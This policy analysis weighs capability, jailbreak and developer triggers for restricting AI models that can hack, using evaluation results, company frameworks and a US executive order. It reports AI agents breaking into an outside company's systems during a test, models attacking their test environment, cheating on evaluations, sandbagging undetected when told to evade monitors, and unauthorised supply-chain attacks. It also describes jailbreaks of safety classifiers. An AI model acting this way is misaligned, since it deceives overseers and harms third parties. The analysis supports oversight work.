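# What should trigger restrictions on AI models that can hack: capability, specific exploits or the developer

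## Three possible triggers and what each one measures

Governments and AI developers restrict models that can break into computer systems. A developer may keep a model from general release, offer it only to vetted customers, or add filters that block risky requests. A government may bar exports or demand testing before release. Each restriction needs a trigger, the fact that brings it into force. Since 2025 the debate has centred on three possible triggers: how capable the model is, whether someone has demonstrated a particular way to misuse it, and who made it.

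### What a hacking model does

An intruder first needs a vulnerability, a mistake in software that lets an outsider do something its developers never intended. The next step is often a proof of concept, code that shows the flaw is real and reachable but does no damage by itself. The attacker then needs a software exploit, code that does damage by using the flaw to, say, run the attacker's own program on someone else's machine. A sophisticated exploit can take a person days or weeks to write, according to IAPS's *Mythos and the Evolving Cyber Landscape*.

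Recent models differ most in this last step. *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) describes ExploitBench, a benchmark that gives a model 41 already patched flaws in V8, the engine that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser. Every model compared could trigger the flaws. Claude Mythos Preview, a model from the US company Anthropic, also ran code of its choosing in 21 of the 41 cases. Only one other model on the scoreboard did so, in 2 cases, with the help of proprietary software built around it. Anthropic published the paper on its site, but the academics who wrote the benchmark checked the transcripts. The model receives each flaw and its patch at the start, so the score measures exploit writing but not the search for flaws.

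A real attack also strings many steps together across a network. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests this on "cyber ranges", simulated networks that a model has to take over. The range in AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* (April 2026) has 32 steps and would take a human expert an estimated 20 hours. Mythos Preview finished it in 3 of 10 attempts. The range had no active defenders and no penalty for tripping alarms, so AISI drew no conclusion about well-defended systems. By December the institute had a harder range with stronger security controls and no deliberately planted way in. Constantin (2026) reported in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, with its safeguards switched off, completed this range in all 12 runs, at a median cost of $168.

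Defenders do nearly all of this too, which is why the abilities are called dual use. A security team looks for flaws so it can fix them, and writes proofs of concept to learn which ones are urgent. *US Limits on Anthropic Fable AI Could Hurt Cybersecurity* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) reports that Mozilla used Mythos Preview to identify 271 vulnerabilities, which it then fixed in a single version of Firefox. A developer also can't simply leave hacking skill out of training. AISI regards it as increasingly a by-product of general gains in programming and autonomy, according to The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests*.

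Attackers and defenders may not gain equally from AI. Dave Chismon of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) argued in September 2026 that defenders cannot yet use AI as freely as attackers can. Martin (2026) reported this warning in *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders*, but also noted that software makers had been issuing patches at record rates and that nobody had yet observed a comparable rise in attacks.

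### Trigger, restriction and the people it binds

Arguments about these rules tend to mix up three questions: what triggers the restriction, what the restriction is, and whom it binds. Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025) separate the first two in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*. They point out that a law could be triggered by the computing power used to train one model and then impose duties on the developer's whole business, including how it guards against sabotage by its own staff. The US order of June 2026 against two Anthropic models was triggered by a reported jailbreak, took the form of an export control, and cut off access for foreign users. Someone could accept any one of those choices and reject the other two.

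Restrictions based on who developed a model are especially easy to confuse with restrictions based on who uses it. A ban on models from a given country depends on the developer, while a ban on foreign customers depends on the user. Developers also distinguish between users. In June 2026, Anthropic released a single underlying model as Fable 5, with strong safeguards, for the public, and as Mythos 5, with fewer safeguards, for a small group of trusted partners. This rule is based on the user and would work the same way if another company had built the model.

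### The three triggers and their variants

A capability trigger restricts a model when its ability passes a set level. The direct version measures that ability. OpenAI, for example, rates a model "Critical" if, among other routes, it can find previously unknown flaws in many hardened real-world systems and build working software exploits for them with no human help. Turning that description into a numerical cut-off requires choosing a test, and the choice can change which models are restricted. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model solved 63% of the "Easy" challenges on one suite and 39% of the "Hard" ones, while OpenAI's earlier GPT-5.6 Sol solved 14% and 17%. A 50% cut-off on the easy set would restrict Astra but not Sol, while the same cut-off on the hard set would restrict neither. (Sol did slightly better on the hard set than on the easy one, which is a reason not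 to rely too heavily on the labels.) The score also depends on how long the tester lets the model work. AISI found that Mythos Preview was still improving at the limit of 100 million tokens, the word fragments in which models read and write.

The indirect version replaces the test with a proxy that is easier to measure. California's bill SB 1047, which the governor vetoed in 2024, would have covered models trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> computing operations. Ball and Ramakrishnan object that OpenAI's small o1-mini almost certainly fell below that threshold but beat many leading models at coding.

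An exploit-based trigger responds to a way of misusing the model. One variant takes effect when someone demonstrates a jailbreak, a way of prompting a model that gets past its safeguards (unlike a software exploit, which is used against other software). Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) sorts jailbreaks by how much they unlock, which varies enormously. The company uses classifiers, smaller AI systems that detect and block risky requests. As a safety margin, it sets them to block many requests that are probably harmless too. A minor jailbreak gets only these probably harmless requests through. A narrow harmful jailbreak unlocks one specific dangerous behaviour, and a universal one unlocks a whole class of them. Anthropic had a stake in the distinction, since it considered the jailbreak behind the June order a minor one, but the distinction is still sound. *New framework grades AI jailbreaks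 across capability gains* (Ferreira, 2026) describes a severity scale that the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, has since proposed.

The other exploit-based variant defines a class of offensive tasks in advance, such as chaining several software exploits together, and restricts any model that performs them. The restriction can take effect before a model performs these tasks in the wild, but the rule is hard to draft because penetration testers, whom companies hire to attack their own networks, perform the same tasks.

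A developer-based trigger depends on who made the model, and its variants measure different things. A trigger based on the developer's size uses size as a proxy for capability. Ball and Ramakrishnan give the example of covering any firm that spends over $1 billion a year on AI research and development, reasoning that leading companies change more slowly than leading models. They have in mind broad duties such as disclosure and risk management, and they concede that the approach may be inadequate once dangerous abilities spread to models well behind the frontier. A trigger based on country of origin measures which government could pressure the developer. A rule that names a single company measures nothing unless the government gives its reasons. AISI found that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had a similar level of cyberattack capability to Anthropic's Mythos Preview, so a rule naming only Anthropic would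 have missed a similarly capable model.

### Uplift

None of these facts is quite the thing that a regulator cares about, which is uplift: what an attacker can do with the model minus what the same attacker could do without it. In symbols,

$$U = S_{\text{with}} - S_{\text{without}}$$

where *S* is, for instance, the share of break-ins that succeed. Researchers can estimate it with a controlled trial in which one group has the model and another does not. How much uplift is too much remains a separate choice, and developers do not always make it. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) criticises one framework for tying its cyber threshold to "material uplift" without giving a figure.

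The "without" term includes every other tool and model available to the attacker, so a model's uplift shrinks as its rivals catch up, even if the model never changes. Uplift also depends on whether one subtracts or divides. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) uses a ratio for the volume of attacks, dividing attempts per attacker times number of attackers with AI by the same product without it. By division, a novice who goes from 1 success in 100 attempts to 4 gains more than an expert who goes from 40 to 70 (a factor of 4 versus 1.75), but by subtraction the expert gains more (30 percentage points versus 3).

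The volume of attacks should be measured separately. The NCSC reported a marked rise in AI-assisted attacks from September 2026, and *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026) quotes the agency's view that none of the weaknesses involved were new. The attackers had gained speed, scale and persistence, at lower cost. A measure of success per attempt could easily miss these gains.

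### Four invented models

Suppose a test has 100 break-in tasks, and a moderately skilled attacker with existing tools completes 20 of them. Four models are then released. The second column gives each model's score with safeguards off, as AISI would test it. The sixth gives the attacker's score when using the model as released.

| Model | Score, safeguards off | Safeguards | Weights | Maker | Attacker's score | Uplift |
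|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alder | 70% | strong | closed | large US firm | 22% | 2 points |
| Birch | 65% | weak | closed | large US firm | 60% | 40 points |
| Cedar | 45% | removable | open | small US firm | 45% | 25 points |
| Dogwood | 25% | weak | closed | mid-sized foreign firm | 25% | 5 points |

Open weights are a model's numerical parameters, published so that anyone can download them, run the model and remove its safeguards. Suppose also that researchers have published a narrow jailbreak of Alder and a universal one of Birch, and that only the two large firms spend over $1 billion a year. If an uplift above 10 points justifies a restriction, then Birch and Cedar should be restricted, but not Alder or Dogwood.

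| Trigger | Models restricted | Needless | Missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score of 50% or more | Alder, Birch | Alder | Cedar |
| Score of 40% or more | Alder, Birch, Cedar | Alder | none |
| Any published jailbreak | Alder, Birch | Alder | Cedar |
| Published universal jailbreak | Birch | none | Cedar |
| Can ever write a software exploit | all four | Alder, Dogwood | none |
| Foreign maker | Dogwood | Dogwood | Birch, Cedar |
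| Maker spends over $1 billion | Alder, Birch | Alder | Cedar |

Three different rules (the 50% score, any published jailbreak, and spending) produce the same list here only because of the particular numbers. If Birch's maker blocks the published jailbreak but leaves the safeguards vulnerable to the next one, the jailbreak rule no longer covers Birch, but the other two still do. If Cedar's next version scores 55%, only the score rule covers it.

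The universal-jailbreak rule appears best at avoiding needless restrictions, but its row applies only once the jailbreak is published. Before then, the rule restricts nothing, even though Birch gives the same 40 points to anyone who has found the jailbreak privately. The rule never restricts Cedar, because nobody bothers to jailbreak a model whose safeguards any user can delete.

Alder's case is debatable, because its restriction is needless only if the safeguards hold and nobody steals the weights. A thief with a copy of Alder would score 70%, an uplift of 50 points and the largest of the four. So a high score with safeguards off seems a good reason to require the developer to guard the weights closely, but a weaker reason to keep the filtered product from the public. The gap between Alder and Birch is realistic. When the research group FAR.AI tested four leading models for *Introducing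 the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), the safeguards of two held, and those of the other two broke for under $300 each.

### How to judge a trigger

As in the example, measuring a trigger's accuracy means counting both needless restrictions and misses. One common failure is a legal rule that relies unsuccessfully on a proxy, which LawAI's *What Should be Internationalised in AI Governance?* calls "governance misspecification". Accuracy also trades off against speed. A regulator can know a company's spending before training begins and a test score only once there is a model to test, while a public jailbreak usually turns up after release.

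A firm can evade a rule by training just under a compute line or by spreading its spending across subsidiaries, though Ball and Ramakrishnan think courts already have the tools to deal with subsidiaries. They raise a worse problem, that rules triggered directly by dangerous properties give developers a reason not to look for them. The public currently depends largely on developers to look for these properties.

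A trigger can also give officials too much discretion. The advocacy group ARI (2026) complained in August that the Trump administration was regularly preventing releases of leading models "based on unspecified criteria". When the criteria are unstated, developers cannot tell whether they have met them, and outsiders cannot tell whether officials blocked a release for security reasons or because of a grudge.

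Even a small restriction can also hinder defenders. Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocks the technique behind the June order in over 99% of cases, but the company says it also flags harmless requests more often during routine coding and debugging.

Finally, rules in this field become outdated within months. AISI warned in April 2026 that ranges without defences would soon stop distinguishing between the strongest models. It spent five months designing and building a hardened replacement, which two OpenAI models solved the first time AISI tested them on it. Henry de Zoete, the institute's chief executive, wrote, "We expected this range to hold for a lot longer."

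## Capability thresholds that developers set for themselves

The companies that build the strongest models each publish a frontier AI framework, which sets out in advance which abilities would make a model dangerous and what the company will do once a model has them. The Frontier Model Forum's *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026) compares the cyber thresholds of six companies and describes four ways of setting one. A compute threshold is the easiest to measure. A risk threshold caps the likelihood or severity of harm, which is what people care about but is very hard to estimate. An outcome threshold is based on how far a model helps to bring about a given attack scenario. Most of the companies use the fourth kind, capability thresholds, on the grounds that they track risk better than compute does and are easier to measure than risk itself. The report came out of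 discussions among those same companies, so it is better evidence of what they agree on than of whether they are right.

### What the thresholds say

The wording below dates from February 2026, and OpenAI still used almost the same text for its top level in September. A "zero-day" is a flaw the software's maker does not yet know about, so no patch exists.

| Developer | Level | Ability that crosses it |
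|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | High | Removes "existing bottlenecks to scaling cyber operations", by automating either whole operations against "reasonably hardened targets" or the discovery and exploitation of useful vulnerabilities |
| OpenAI | Critical | Builds working zero-day exploits "of all severity levels" for many hardened, critical real-world systems with no human help; or plans and carries out a novel attack on hardened targets from start to finish, given only a general goal |
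| Google DeepMind | Cyber uplift level 1 | Gives enough uplift in high-impact attacks to cause "additional expected harm at severe scale" |
| Anthropic | Cyber Operations | Can "significantly enhance or automate sophisticated destructive cyber attacks", for instance by finding new chains of zero-day exploits, writing complex malware or running large intrusions that are hard to detect |

The Frontier Model Forum finds that most of the companies' thresholds are based on a model's ability to help people with little expertise carry out sophisticated attacks, or to carry out a whole attack alone. The second ability worries the companies because software can attack many targets at once without needing to stop. Nearly every company also treats the discovery of zero-days as a major marker.

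The companies have not agreed on what the key terms mean. The forum concedes that each developer must decide for itself how much uplift counts as "significant". There is little consensus on what makes a target well protected either. Meta gives the most concrete example, a corporate network with every patch installed and multi-factor login. The thresholds also focus on low-skilled attackers and mostly leave out the highly skilled, well-funded groups that could do the most harm, though the highest thresholds at OpenAI and Microsoft are partial exceptions.

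Google DeepMind's wording is hard to apply for another reason. Expected harm depends on how many attacks people attempt (*N*), what share succeed (*S*) and how much damage each success does (*D*). Read literally, the threshold asks whether

$$\Delta H = N_{\text{with}}S_{\text{with}}D_{\text{with}} - N_{\text{without}}S_{\text{without}}D_{\text{without}}$$

is large enough to be severe. A laboratory can estimate *S*, but *N* depends on how many criminals take up the model, and *D* on what they choose to attack. Suppose a model doubles the success rate from 2% to 4% and makes attacks so cheap that attempts rise from 1,000 to 5,000, with $1 million of damage per success. Expected harm goes from $20 million to $200 million, and a test of the success rate would pick up only a factor of two. OpenAI's wording describes tasks that a tester can set, which makes it easier to check, but it says less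 about how much damage would follow.

### Claude Mythos Preview and Project Glasswing

In April 2026 Anthropic kept Claude Mythos Preview from general release because of its hacking ability. NCSC New Zealand's *A new frontier in artificial intelligence*, a government briefing, repeats the company's account that the model can find zero-days in code and turn them into working exploits. The briefing adds that Mythos had already found thousands of serious vulnerabilities. These abilities are close to the first example in Anthropic's threshold.

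Anthropic gave the model to selected organisations, under a programme called Project Glasswing, so that they could secure their own software. If a software maker finds a flaw and ships a patch before attackers have an equally good model, those attackers will be too late to exploit the flaw against users who install the patch. But defenders keep this head start only until another developer releases a comparable model, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 reached a similar level within about a month.

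The 271 flaws that Mozilla found in Firefox are the clearest sign of a benefit to defenders. But an older model or Mozilla's existing tools might have found some of them with the same effort, so the count doesn't measure uplift.

*Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?*, a June 2026 review of the public evidence by the research group Epoch AI, found that Mythos was about seven months ahead of trend at exploiting flaws, but that its practical gain in finding them was unclear. Results on ExploitBench, which tests only exploit writing, are consistent with the gain in exploiting flaws.

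If Epoch is right, the case for restricting Mythos becomes somewhat stronger and the case for Glasswing somewhat weaker. Attackers can already choose from many published flaws that their victims haven't patched, so a model that writes better exploits helps them immediately. Defenders need help finding flaws. Exploit writing does help them decide which flaws to fix first, but that is a smaller benefit than Glasswing was meant to give them.

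### How OpenAI came to rate GPT-6 Astra Critical

In February 2026, OpenAI released the first model it treated as High for cybersecurity. In August, it announced that it could not rule out the Critical level for GPT-6 Astra, which it had not yet released. It confirmed the Critical rating on 1 September, the first for any of its models.

OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, but the flaws in that benchmark were already public and may have been in the model's training data. OpenAI therefore built a private version from 20 serious, more recently revealed flaws in the same JavaScript engine. Astra got its own code to run far more often than the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol did, and used far fewer tokens. During the tests, it also discovered two zero-days and combined them into an exploit chain.

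Human experts then led tests against a hardened browser and a hardened operating system. In the browser test, Astra built a chain of exploits that worked as soon as the browser opened a web file. The chain escaped the sandbox meant to contain web content and ran commands on the computer. In the operating system test, Astra combined several flaws to go from an ordinary user account to root, the account that controls the whole machine.

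This is strong evidence of skill, though it does not match the threshold's wording exactly. The first route to Critical requires exploits in "many" critical systems, developed without human intervention. OpenAI described results on a JavaScript engine, a browser and an operating system. Amelia Glaese, a vice-president of research at OpenAI, described Astra's autonomy a little more loosely, telling reporters that it works "without a person guiding each step", according to Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026). The security firm Irregular found that Astra solved none of the "Elite" challenges in its suite. A company that wanted to avoid the rating could have used these points to argue against it. OpenAI accepted the rating despite its drawbacks, which counts in its favour, but the decision still rested on the company's judgement.

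### What follows when a model crosses

A Critical rating at OpenAI requires stronger safeguards, first during development and then before release, but does not ban the model. OpenAI says the safeguards have to cover both a malicious user directing the model and the model taking harmful actions that nobody authorised.

The second danger explains why some of the restrictions apply inside the company. In an earlier incident, AI agents taking a hacking test called ExploitGym broke into the systems of Hugging Face, an outside company that hosts AI models. Astra was not involved, but OpenAI paused some of its training, including part of Astra's, for two weeks while it isolated its training systems and added monitoring. It held back certain larger training runs for longer. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) lists further steps, such as encrypting saved copies of the model to guard against theft of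 the weights and requiring the model to pass an alignment test before staff could use it.

For the public, OpenAI limited what the model will do. It trained Astra to refuse harmful requests, put classifiers around it and set stricter limits for accounts that look risky. On the company's set of cyber jailbreaks, Astra refused 91.5% of requests, against 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. That still leaves 8.5%, and an attacker can try again. If ten attempts each had an independent 8.5% chance of getting through, the chance that at least one succeeded would be

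$$1 - 0.915^{10} \approx 59\%$$

Real attempts are not independent, and a classifier or an account ban may stop an attacker when the model fails to refuse. The calculation still shows why OpenAI doesn't rely on refusals alone.

OpenAI lets vetted users do more security work with its models than the public can. At launch, the public version of GPT-6 Astra handled defensive work such as secure code review but blocked the creation of exploits, according to Android Central's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra with hacking risks in check*. OpenAI first opened advanced security work to a small group of testers and planned to extend it to more defenders through its Daybreak Blue programme. It kept this arrangement for GPT-6.2 Astra in November. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) describes a version that refuses fewer requests, which only approved security users can use and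 which OpenAI still monitors.

The reasoning matches the case of the hypothetical model Alder, where strong safeguards made a ban on the public product unnecessary. A ban would also take the tool away from people who fix software. Vetting users lets a developer respond differently to a penetration tester and an anonymous stranger who make the same request, but it also leaves a private company to decide who counts as a defender. Approved accounts are also targets for theft, which is presumably one reason OpenAI keeps monitoring approved users.

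OpenAI warned that Astra's safeguards would cause users more friction than it ultimately wanted and might interrupt legitimate work with no obvious connection to security. When the monitor pauses a task in ChatGPT or in Codex, OpenAI's coding tool, the user may get a prompt to review the action. For developers using the API, the task stops without that option.

### What the UK institute's ranges found

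OpenAI wrote the Critical threshold, ran the tests and judged the results. The best outside check so far comes from the UK's AISI, which tests models on simulated networks.

The Last Ones, an earlier range from the AI Security Institute (AISI), has about 20 machines across four subnetworks, and its designers planted a chain of weaknesses leading from the first foothold to the final goal. In April, Mythos Preview completed an average of 22 of the 32 steps per attempt, according to AISI, compared with 16 for the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, also from Anthropic. *Claude Mythos Solves 32-Step AISI Hack In 6 Of 10 Attempts* reports that a later version of Mythos Preview did better and was the first model to finish Cooling Tower, a simulated industrial control system.

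Zero Energy, the hardened range that followed, simulates the network of a fictional company that does sensitive commercial research. The AI Security Institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that the institute consulted the NCSC on the design and that security experts reviewed it.

The last column of the table gives a 95% confidence interval for each true success rate, calculated from the published counts by the exact binomial method.

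| Range | Model | Complete runs | Consistent true rates |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Last Ones | Mythos Preview, April version | 3 of 10 | 7% to 65% |
| The Last Ones | GPT-5.5 | 3 of 10 | 7% to 65% |
| The Last Ones | Mythos Preview, later version | 6 of 10 | 26% to 88% |
| Cooling Tower | Mythos Preview, later version | 3 of 10 | 7% to 65% |
| Zero Energy | GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 | 72% to 100% |
| Zero Energy | GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 74% to 100% |

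Ten attempts are not many. The rise from 3 to 6 on The Last Ones could easily be luck, and nobody should hang a restriction on it. The Zero Energy results are a different matter, since even the bottom of the interval is above 70%. (GPT-6 Astra had a twelfth run, which an unrelated technical fault cut short.)

GPT-5.6 Sol failed every attempt at the Zero Energy range. In July it had the best result of any model on another range, The Last Ones, ahead of Anthropic's Mythos 5, according to The Decoder. AISI says Sol might have succeeded at Zero Energy with more time, more tokens or different prompts, so its failure doesn't show that it can't do the task.

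The median cost per successful attack also fell, from $429 with GPT-6 Astra to $168 with GPT-6.2 Astra. GPT-6.2 Astra's best run took 5 hours 18 minutes and used about $50 of computing. Thesis9 points out that some coverage compared those five hours with the five months AISI spent building the range, although attacking a network and building one are different tasks. No one has published a human team's time on Zero Energy.

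Several conditions favoured the models:

- AISI tested them without the safeguards that OpenAI applies to its public products.
- The network had automated security controls, but nobody was watching it and responding.
- A configuration mistake gave the models more access to internal systems at the start than AISI had intended. They still had no login details, but in effect they began like an intruder who already had a foothold.

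Other conditions made the test harder for the models, which had no internet access. The range was smaller than most corporate networks and had no cloud systems or real users, so the models had less to search but also fewer ways to break in. AISI describes the results as a lower bound.

AISI says its results support OpenAI's Critical rating for both models, in particular the second route to that rating, a novel attack on a hardened target from start to finish. Both models formed hypotheses about the network, tested them and built their own tools, which AISI had not seen on its ranges before. This fits "novel" well, but the evidence for "from start to finish" is weaker, because the configuration mistake spared the models part of the first stage, getting in from outside. AISI plans to test the two starting points separately in the next version of the range. Until then, the public evidence for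 the rating consists of OpenAI's work on breaking into hardened software and AISI's work on moving through a hardened network, and neither covers the whole criterion.

### How far the results depend on the test

The computing budget that a tester allows affects a model's score. It also affects how fast the field seems to be moving, according to *Updates on AISI's work*, the AI Security Institute's list of its publications. A threshold that doesn't specify a budget is therefore incomplete, because a company could run a short test in good faith and miss an ability that a patient attacker would find. The Critical threshold doesn't name a test either, though the choice of test can change the result. Astra got a perfect score on ExploitBench but 42.4% on ExploitGym.

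Tests of how a model behaves are even more fragile, and the safeguards that a Critical rating requires depend partly on them. After the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI gave Astra some of ExploitGym's hardest tasks in a simulation to see whether it would attack the surrounding security systems instead of solving the problem. Astra never did, whereas GPT-5.6 Sol tried to in 56% of tests. By contrast, the AI Security Institute's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026) found that Astra carried out unauthorised supply-chain attacks more often than Sol or GPT-5.5 did in a hacking test simulated by another AI system. In a supply-chain attack, an intruder goes after a target through software or services that the target relies on.

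The results likely differ because the experiments gave the models different opportunities to misbehave. OpenAI watched for attacks on the systems guarding the test, and AISI watched for attacks on third parties. Protections can't explain the difference, since both experiments switched off the ones that would normally block such actions. A developer with only OpenAI's result and a regulator with only AISI's would disagree about which model is safer, with the developer choosing Astra.

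A model can also distort its own score. AISI found in July that models cheated in all of its cyber evaluations. Cheating can inflate a score if the model gets the answer by a route the testers left open by mistake. Sandbagging, or doing badly on purpose, lowers the score, and is the more serious error for a capability threshold because it could leave a dangerous model below the line. OpenAI reports that Astra can sandbag without detection when testers push it to evade its monitors. The company says that these findings come largely from tests in which it tells the model to hide, and that Astra breaks security restrictions less often than Sol overall. It still takes the trend seriously, and says the field needs ways to audit models without relying on their written reasoning.

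The tests also lack defenders, and RAND's *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* argues that they need people or systems that fight back. On a live network, a noisy attack may set off an alarm in the first hour, so a model that finishes a range in five hours may be stopped long before then. AISI's result doesn't show whether Astra could avoid detection, so how much protection this gives is unknown. A range could also be harder than a real network. RAND saw one model save time and money by using progress that a different model had already made against the same target. A real network may still have openings left over from an earlier break-in, while an evaluator would normally give each model a clean copy.

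NCSC's *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026) argued that progress in AI had changed every organisation's risk calculation. The agency published it in response to the Zero Energy results, without waiting for a test with defenders. The argument seems right as advice to defenders, who lose little by preparing for an attack that turns out to be harder than it looked. A threshold that restricts a product needs better evidence, because harm can come from restricting a product unnecessarily or from failing to restrict a dangerous one.

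### Who holds the company to its threshold

Companies can revise the thresholds they set, and sometimes have good reasons to. The Frontier Model Forum notes that an advanced ability today may be routine defensive practice later, and that companies have to keep updating their understanding of the threats. A fixed threshold would also end up restricting models whose uplift has shrunk to almost nothing. But a company is most likely to notice that its threshold is out of date when a profitable model is about to cross it, and outsiders may not be able to tell whether it revised the threshold for good reasons or to avoid restricting that model. It would help if companies published the old and new wording side by side, with reasons, well before they had a model that the change would exempt from restrictions.

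A company can also relax its view of which safeguards are good enough without changing the wording. OpenAI itself decided what counted as sufficient when it concluded that Astra's safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm. In its defence, the company can point out that the rating led it to delay parts of Astra's development and release for several weeks, and it says that developers must be willing to slow down when protections fall short.

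Outside scrutiny helps, but it can come late. AISI tested GPT-6 Astra for unauthorised attacks before the model's release on 3 September, but published its findings on 28 September. It published the Zero Energy results on 1 December, almost three months after the release. Those results cover only OpenAI's models so far, although AISI expects to test other companies' models on the same range. The US government now has its own threshold but keeps the details classified, so outsiders can compare a model only with the thresholds that companies publish.

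The pace of progress makes late checks more costly. AISI estimates how long a task, measured by the time a human expert would need, a model can finish alone with 80% reliability. In November 2025 it thought this length doubled every 8 months. By February 2026 it had cut the figure to 4.7 months, and Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then beat that trend too, according to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections*. If the length doubles every *d* months, then over *t* months it grows by a factor of

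$$g = 2^{t/d}$$

A developer that tests every six months would see growth of about 1.7 times between tests at the older rate and 2.4 times at the newer one. A model could score comfortably below a threshold in one round and its successor well above it in the next, with no test in between.

Developers usually leave a margin. Several frameworks have lower levels that trigger safeguards before a model reaches the most dangerous one, and OpenAI was already treating its models as High before Astra. In August it went further, scaling up its security controls and safeguard testing to suit a Critical model while it still couldn't tell whether Astra was one. It confirmed the Critical rating within about a month and released the model two days later.

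## The classified capability threshold in Executive Order 14409

Executive Order 14409, which President Trump signed on 2 June 2026, created a secret US government threshold for hacking ability. An intelligence agency applies it, whereas companies publish the wording of their own thresholds and decide for themselves when a model has crossed them. A model above the government's threshold is a "covered frontier model". The order invites developers to let the government examine covered models before release, but it doesn't ban them.

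### What the order requires

The main provisions are in section 3 of the order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). It gave three bodies 60 days to build a "classified benchmarking process" for the cyber abilities of AI models, set the threshold, and design a voluntary framework for working with developers. The three were the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA), which gathers electronic intelligence, and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which helps protect civilian networks.

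The NSA director makes the "determination" after consulting CISA, the National Cyber Director, the president's science adviser and others. Read strictly, "determination" means setting the threshold, because that is the subject of the order's preceding sentence. Mingyan Liu, in the Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026), reads it as also covering decisions on individual models. That reading is more practical, since somebody has to apply the threshold and the order names nobody else. The agencies share their assessments with developers and researchers only "as appropriate", so a developer may never learn how its model did.

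Under the framework, a developer can ask whether a model it is building is covered. It can then give the government access for up to 30 days, with protections for confidentiality and intellectual property, and help choose "trusted partners" who also get the model early. The 30 days run up to the date when the developer plans to release the model to "other trusted partners", not to public release, as news reports often say. The order doesn't limit how long those partners can have the model before the public does. If a developer gave the government 30 days and the partners another three weeks, the public would get the model 51 days after the government did.

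Another clause provides that nothing in section 3 authorises a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models. This gives developers limited protection because it applies only to section 3, and section 5 preserves all of agencies' existing powers under other laws. Section 5 also gives no one a right to enforce the order in court, so a developer couldn't rely on the order to sue if officials kept a model for 40 days.

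The label also has a defensive use. Section 2 directs CISA to help organizations such as rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get access to cybersecurity tools, including covered models where appropriate.

### How the signed order differs from the May draft

The White House dropped an earlier draft in May. The lobbying firm BGR compares that draft with the signed order in *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026) and finds two notable differences in the section on frontier models. The draft allowed the government up to 90 days of access, which some industry officials wanted to cut to 14. The signed order allows up to 30 and adds the Secretary of Commerce to the officials the three bodies must consult.

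Accounts of the draft conflict on whether 90 days was a minimum or a maximum. On 20 May, Axios' *Scoop* (2026) described access "at least 90 days" before public release, which would make it a minimum. Either way, the cut was large. David Sacks, an adviser to Trump, called the cut a "game changer" because it let companies comply without delaying their releases, according to Insurance Journal (2026). Officials had earlier considered making government approval of new AI systems mandatory.

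Adding Commerce matters because the department contains the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the government's civilian testing unit for AI models. But the order does not list Commerce among the bodies the NSA director is to consult on the determination itself. Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time* relays a Wall Street Journal report that officials told CAISI to stop publishing its model reviews while agencies carried out the order. The government was building a classified source of test results at the time.

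### The framework of August 2026

The White House announced on 3 August that it had finished the framework by the 1 August deadline. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had commented on a draft, according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors*. On 4 August officials went through the framework with a group of companies that also included Meta, Microsoft and Nvidia. 高 (2026), in *白宫召集AI巨头闭门会，美版AI模型监管框架确定了？*, a report for the Chinese business outlet Yicai, put the number of companies at more than ten and said those present were still discussing whether they needed another meeting to settle details, which suggests the framework was not quite finished.

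The officials told the companies that the White House would not publish the framework. Public information about it comes mainly from people who attended or heard about the briefings, and much of that information first appeared on 4 August in Axios' *Scoop* (2026).

| Question | Signed order | Press accounts of the framework |
|---|---|---|
| Which models are covered? | Those above a classified threshold of cyber ability | Closed models that are "state-of-the-art" and pose national security risks, with neither term clearly defined |
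| What does the government get? | Access for up to 30 days | The same, preferably to a version close to release |
| Who reviews the model? | The NSA director makes the determination | Officials from several agencies, with no single office in charge |
| How is the model protected? | "Appropriate" security and confidentiality rules | High-security storage, detailed access logs and limits on which employees can use it |
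| Who is a trusted partner? | Developers and the government choose together | No known criteria |

If the leaked definition is accurate, the framework's trigger no longer depends on capability alone. Whether a model is closed has nothing to do with how well it hacks, and excluding open models raises separate problems. "National security risks" could also include much more than hacking. "State-of-the-art" is a relative standard, so a model could stop qualifying when a rival overtakes it. This makes some sense, because a model adds less to what attackers can do as they gain equally good alternatives. But it could also exempt a dangerous model merely because a more dangerous one exists.

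The limit on employees is ambiguous too. Nolan (2026), in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy*, takes it to mean that a company's own staff would be restricted in using their model during the review, but the reported wording could equally refer to government employees. On Nolan's reading, the limit would cover internal use, which many proposals for regulating AI leave out.

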